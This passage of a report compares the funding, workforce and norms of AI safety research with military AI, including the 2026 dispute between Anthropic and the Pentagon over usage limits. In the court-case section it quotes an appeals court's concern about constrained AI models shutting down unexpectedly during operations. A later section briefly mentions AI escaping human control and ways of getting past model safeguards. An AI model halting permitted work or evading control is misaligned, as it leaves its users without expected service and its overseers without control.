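Companies' contributions to shared funds raise a different concern, because the research often studies their own models. Four technology companies back the British Alignment Project, mostly with unpublished sums, so it is hard to judge how much the fund depends on them. An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, managed the AI Safety Fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by four large AI companies, announced the next grants itself. There is no public evidence that a company blocked a project in either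 fund, but applicants might avoid proposing studies that would embarrass a backer, and lists of awards would not show this.

### From safety to security and standards

Governments can steer research more directly than donors because they control the institutes they pay for. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept working on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. Safety research in the narrow sense also continued, as the institute launched the Alignment Project after the renaming.

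The American institute changed more. Under the Biden administration, its mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against foreign regulation of American technology. Individual rights were no longer part of the mission, although the Trump administration's FY2027 request would have the centre promote free speech and "American values".

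The centre, now CAISSI, has since had little stable leadership. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. In the November 2026 Associated Press report published by ABC News, two former government officials said anonymously that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

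CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, which is easier to confirm than its new reporting line. In August, Congress began asking why the centre no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Critics fear that officials could change or hide findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It could gain a larger budget and still lose the freedom to publish bad news.

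The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has also removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*). There is no evidence that officials have altered a CAISI result. But while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders could not detect such a change or tell whether it is testing fewer models.

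A philanthropic donor can refuse to renew a grant, but an independent research group can usually still publish findings that the donor dislikes. British ministers have more power over UK AISI, which is part of a government department, than donors have over independent groups.

### Have donors narrowed the field?

Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that donors linked to effective altruism have drawn attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Coefficient Giving's funding calls give this criticism some support. None of the 21 topics in its 2025 call concerns discrimination, privacy or jobs. Its September 2026 call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, automatically filters out proposals that are not directly about catastrophic risks from AI.

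Donors do fund some broader work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10 million to $30 million Coefficient call on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. That is 1% to 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026. SFF's fairness panel directed 5% of the money in the 2025 round and 13% in 2026. Its 2025 grants included $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University.

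The donors' best reply is that they paid for work nobody else would fund. Redwood's early grants fit that description, and DARPA has since asked universities to work on similar problems. Without the donors, most of this money would probably not have gone to research on discrimination. They may still have drawn scarce researchers and political attention away from that research, but funding records cannot show how often that happened.

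Coefficient's staff also blame a shortage of good proposals. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2025) said that most useful activities had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders did not receive promising applications. His examples included policy work in neglected countries and better specifications for how models should behave. The explanation is plausible, but applicants respond to what funders advertise. A researcher who sees a high bar on one topic and a star on another has a good reason not to propose work on the first.

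Some people in AI safety also complain that donors prefer experiments on current models to theory about how advanced AI might reason. In the LessWrong analysis, theory and broad strategy fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. But those percentages represent about six of nine events in the first period and about five of 82, excluding grants, in the second. By this rough count, theory did not clearly shrink in absolute terms, much like fundamental physics in Kevles's account of the Cold War, while experimental work grew.

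## How does the money shape who enters each field and the norms they learn?

Money affects who enters each field mainly through the conditions attached to it. The Pentagon's main scholarship-for-service programme excludes most foreign students and requires years of work for the military. AI safety programmes accept people from many countries for a few months, after which participants have to find a job. There is much less evidence about what people in either field come to believe. The dispute that began in early 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic is the best recent test of whether a customer can change a company's norms. Several rival companies accepted the Pentagon's terms, while Anthropic gave up all but two of its limits on military use.

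### The defence path

An American starting a doctorate in machine learning could have the Pentagon pay for it through the SMART scholarship (Science, Mathematics, and Research for Transformation). The scholarship covers full tuition and pays a stipend of $30,000 to $46,000 a year, according to The College Investor's *SMART Scholarship-for-Service Program*. In return, the student must work for the department as a civilian for one year per year of funding, according to the US Department of Defense's *SMART Scholarship-for-Service Program* (2025). A student with four years of funding would receive up to $184,000 in stipends, spend summers as an intern at a military facility and then owe four years of work.

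Wright State University's *SMART paths forward* reports close to 9,000 applicants for the US Defense Department's SMART scholarships, of whom about 8% win an award, or roughly 700 people. This is consistent with the figure of over 600 new awards in *SMART Scholarship-for-Service Program Builds the DoD STEM Workforce*, from the US military's news service, DVIDS. The programme has made more than 5,800 awards since it began, and 91% of scholars complete it. Recipients who break the agreement normally have to repay the money, so the high completion rate is unsurprising and doesn't show how many stay once they are free to leave.

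Military facilities choose the SMART scholars they will later employ. They work out which skills they will need and interview applicants, according to the US Army's *From campus to combat capabilities*, which describes 23 recipients starting at an arsenal in New Jersey. A student who wants to work on AI therefore has to be chosen by a facility that needs an AI specialist. SMART covers science and engineering in general, so only some of its scholars enter AI. If between a tenth and a quarter do, which is a guess, the program trains 60 to 150 future AI staff a year.

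Citizenship rules exclude many candidates regardless of ability. The department's brochure lists only US citizens as eligible, while North Central College's *Science, Mathematics, and Research for Transformation (SMART) Scholarship Program* also lists citizens of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The brochure probably simplifies the rule. Even the longer list leaves out Indian and Chinese students, and foreign students earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science. Scholars must also be able to get and keep a security clearance, and investigators examine such things as foreign contacts, debts and drug use. This probably deters some qualified people from applying, but the award figures don't show how many.

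The National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate (NDSEG) Fellowship pays tuition and a stipend for up to three years. It accepts only US citizens and nationals but has no service obligation, so a fellow can finish a doctorate on a subject the military cares about and then join Google. The Pentagon gets research in a useful field and a larger pool of American specialists, but it can't require any fellow to work for it.

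Publishing rules also differ within the defence path. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of federally funded basic and applied university research, known as fundamental research, should remain unrestricted unless the government classifies them. Outside that category, contractors often need the Pentagon's approval to release even unclassified information, and export rules can stop them from sharing weapons technology with foreign colleagues. Staff with access to the most sensitive material must submit related writing for review, often for life. The SMART scholar could therefore publish a whole thesis and then spend four years on work that never appears in a journal. That would make it harder to return to a university, where hiring committees count papers.

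### The safety path

A software engineer in India who wants to work on AI safety usually starts with a short online course, often from BlueDot, which requires no clearance or particular citizenship. The next step may be a grant to leave a job. BlueDot offers career transition grants of up to $200,000, though they generally start at $20,000. According to Manifund, the application takes about 45 minutes and a decision takes 12 days on average.

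Few people can have received close to the $200,000 maximum, since all the money BlueDot granted in 2026 would have covered only 45 awards of that size. By 1 November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million in total, nearly all of them that year. The 2026 grants averaged about $7,300. Most of the grants are small sums for a project, an event or travel, and Manifund does not show how many recipients later found a job in the field.

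The best-known next step is MATS, a research programme in which established safety researchers mentor fellows. It has offered a stipend of about $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing and computing, and planned around 120 places for summer 2026. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work on AI safety. That figure overstates the programme's effect, because people who apply for a safety fellowship already want such a career, and some would have found one without it.

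Fellows may move on to a nonprofit such as Redwood Research, a public body such as UK AISI or a safety team at an AI company. No job is guaranteed, and many depend on another grant. Long-term support for students seems to be scarcer. The Future of Life Institute paused its doctoral fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reassessed the programme. By contrast, a SMART scholar receives up to five years of funding and a job afterwards. The safety path probably suits people with savings, no dependants and employable skills, although the grant data don't cover recipients' circumstances.

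Civilian AI safety research is open to more nationalities than military AI work, but entry depends on fewer funders. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving, whose choice of topics already influences the field, handed its career transition programme to BlueDot along with a grant to support it. Halcyon Futures, a private funder that incubates new organisations, offers up to $500,000 for a career change and says it has supported 200. Applicants can reach it only by email, so an engineer without contacts in the field may not know whom to write to, or that they can write at all.

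### How many people work in each field?

Nobody has a good count of the people who work on military AI. In December 2023, GAO reported that the Pentagon had not fully defined or identified its own AI workforce. The number can't be worked out from the $4.3 billion the department requested for personnel and training in autonomous warfare, because much of that money would probably pay for people who operate drones rather than develop AI.

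Spending gives a rough estimate of the number of workers. If each full-time worker costs $400,000 a year, including computing and offices, the Pentagon's $0.6 billion to $2.0 billion for narrow military AI would support 1,500 to 5,000 people. This range covers only the United States and leaves out classified programmes. It is too high if much of the money buys software licences.

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety research and about 500 on governance and other non-technical AI safety work. He counted staff organisation by organisation, including some teams inside AI companies. At $400,000 per person, philanthropists' $404 million to $506 million for 2025 would fund 1,010 to 1,265 people, which is close to his total of 1,100. The match is partly luck, since his count includes people paid by companies and governments.

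Both estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more, but they suggest thousands of people work in military AI and around a thousand in AI safety, a much smaller gap than the 10,000 to 1 ratio in the most dramatic budget comparison. An extra hundred trained people would make a visible difference to AI safety, while a single large military contractor could absorb that many with little noticeable effect.

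### Higher pay or more people?

In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee argued in the *American Economic Review* that part of any rise in public research money goes to higher pay for existing scientists. Most research spending goes on salaries, and universities cannot train more scientists quickly, so employers with more money bid against one another for the same people. Using survey data on American pay, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' incomes significantly, particularly in subjects close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve could be 30% to 50% too high. Higher pay also raises costs for firms that get no public money, so they may do less research.

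How many people extra funding draws into a field depends on how much the number of workers grows when pay rises. Suppose a budget pays only for salaries, and let *s* be the percentage by which the number of workers grows when pay rises by 1%. If the budget grows by a factor *g*, pay grows by a factor of *g* to the power 1/(1 + *s*), and the number of workers by a factor of *g* to the power *s*/(1 + *s*). Philanthropic safety funding will grow by a factor of at least 2.5 in 2026. If it grows by 2.5, pay would rise by 84% and the number of workers by 36% with *s* = 0.5. With *s* = 2, pay would rise by 36% and the number of workers by 84%.

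For AI safety, the lower value of *s* seems more realistic over a single year, because training an experienced researcher takes years. The model's estimate of the rise in pay is still too high, since funders also pay for computing and much of the new money is committed over several years. AI companies also compete for the same people and already pay some of them millions of dollars a year, so nonprofits may have to raise salaries even if their funding stays the same.

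The Pentagon is too small a buyer to set the pay of AI researchers generally. Even $2.0 billion a year is at most 1% of the $200 billion or more that companies spend on developing AI. Goolsbee's effect on pay is more likely among people who have both AI skills and a security clearance, because citizenship rules limit their number and the clearance process delays new entrants. This is an inference from the rules, not a finding from pay data.

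Moretti and colleagues, however, found that government research money increased the number of research staff and raised wages only a little. They used data on industries in many countries, whereas Goolsbee studied individual Americans' pay. Both findings could hold if wages rise first and new people arrive later. If so, money for training expands a field more than money for salaries does, because SMART, MATS and BlueDot add workers instead of only competing for existing ones. But a doctoral student who wins a SMART scholarship in 2026 may not start full-time work until 2030.

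### What AI workers think of military work

In 2018, Google employees staged the best-known protest against military AI, over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. About 4,000 employees signed a petition and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out work on weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025.

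In late 2019, CSET surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States, and it published the results in November 2020. About three-quarters felt positive or neutral about working on AI projects with Pentagon funding, and about a quarter felt negative. Many were attracted by interesting problems and by resources they could not get elsewhere, while the main reason against was discomfort with how the military might use the work. Respondents were more willing to help with humanitarian projects than with battlefield ones. Because the sample was small, the share who felt negative has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

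A larger survey from the same period found stronger objections, partly because its questions covered weapons. Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed their colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but were less troubled by other military uses, especially logistics. They also had little trust in national militaries. The two surveys are compatible, since a person could dislike autonomous weapons and still accept Pentagon money for a system that schedules repairs.

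Both surveys are seven years old and predate the widespread use of chatbots and the war in Ukraine. More recent evidence comes mostly from what staff have done. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had asked the chief executive in a letter to refuse, according to The Decoder. They argued that Google could not see or stop harmful uses on networks cut off from the internet, so the only safe choice was to turn down all classified work.

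By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures (Fortune, 2026). Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in 2018 and has more than twice as many now, so the share who signed fell from nearly 5% to about 0.5%. This could mean that employees have become more comfortable with military work, or that protest has become harder, because Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest. Fortune's source for the second explanation was critical of the company, but the explanation is plausible.

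Some staff have objected in other ways. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes an attempt to form the first union at a leading AI laboratory. A senior DeepMind scientist wrote publicly of feeling "incredibly ashamed", according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. These cases show that opposition still exists among researchers, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. They also come only from the technology industry, and people who chose a defence scholarship would probably have different views.

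### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not directly see how the defence department used the model.

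In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

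On 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for the danger of an adversary sabotaging military systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

#### The courts so far

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one of the two designations and blocked both the federal ban and the order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting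 of Anthropic* (2026). That court rejected the retaliation claim.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under only one of the two laws.

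#### The arguments on each side

Supporters of the government say that elected leaders should decide how the country fights. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The appeals court's majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for any exception to the two limits. If that is accurate, the arrangement might not have worked in combat.

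Anthropic replies that it set its limits because its staff know where the model fails, not because it wants to run military operations. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. She also noted that, a day after the designation took effect, a Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. This is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. But it does not answer the simpler argument that a military may refuse a product whose supplier restricts its use, a right that Lin accepted. The two sides disagree more about whether the government may then punish that supplier.

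#### Did the customer change the norms?

The Pentagon changed some of Anthropic's norms through ordinary negotiation, getting the company to give up most of its restrictions before making any threat. Anthropic kept the last two restrictions despite penalties that it said could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Their agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, so the threatened loss was at least ten times the most the Pentagon could have paid under it. Most of the pressure came from the government's power to cut a company off from other customers, which no private buyer has.

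Earlier in the year, OpenAI and xAI accepted the same Pentagon terms as Google, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, for AI on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The deals differ on safety filters. The Decoder reports that OpenAI kept control of its filters, while Google promised to adjust its own when the government asks.

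It is less clear that the Pentagon made these companies change their minds. Google dropped its pledge against weapons a year before Anthropic's punishment, so competition for customers may explain Google's decision equally well. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, which suggests the department was partly choosing companies whose norms already suited it. Google also kept at least one limit. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

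The punishment may also have affected people outside the dispute. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Judge Lin's court that it would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. These predictions came from Anthropic's supporters, and the government pointed out that the company "continues to speak freely". Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for their rival in the Washington case, so the punishment did not silence everyone, though nobody can count the objections that other staff decided not to raise.

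### What each path teaches

The rules on each path are public, but their effect on people's beliefs is mostly guesswork. The table separates the two.

| Norm | Defence path | Safety path | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Clearances, and official review before publication | Company confidentiality, with fewer limits at most nonprofits | Documented |
| Openness | Usual for university research, rare for work on weapons | Usual for nonprofits, partial at companies | Documented in rules, uneven in practice |
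| Accountability | To commanders, Congress and the courts | To employers, boards, donors or ministers | Documented |
| Acceptable use | What the law and weapons rules allow | Often the employer's own limits as well | Documented in contracts |
| Personal beliefs | Military uses come to seem ordinary | Catastrophic risks come to seem urgent | Conjecture |

Civilian safety work is sometimes less open than military-funded research. DARPA's AI Forge asks university teams to release their results under open licences, while the US government's civilian AI testing centre has stopped publishing its research. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. A safety researcher there could face stricter limits on speaking than a university scientist with a Pentagon grant. Some people in the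 safety field also oppose openness, because publishing a way to get past a model's safeguards can help people misuse it. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, a majority of researchers wanted some review of possible harms before publication.

Military and civilian researchers answer to different people. If an Army laboratory wastes money or breaks the law, Congress can hold hearings and auditors can demand its records, though secrecy may keep the public from learning the result. If a safety nonprofit does poor work, the main check is a donor who may not renew its grant. A safety researcher at a company answers to managers who also want to sell the product. This difference supports the government's argument that private firms should not set the rules of war. But the officials who decide which uses of a model are lawful also buy it, and outsiders cannot check how they use it on a classified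 network.

Training could matter most for norms about acceptable use. A SMART scholar spends summers and then years among colleagues for whom weapons are normal work, while a MATS fellow spends three months among people who discuss how AI could escape human control. It would be surprising if neither experience affected their views. But both chose their path, and each programme selected people who already suited it, so a difference in their opinions ten years later could not be attributed to training alone.
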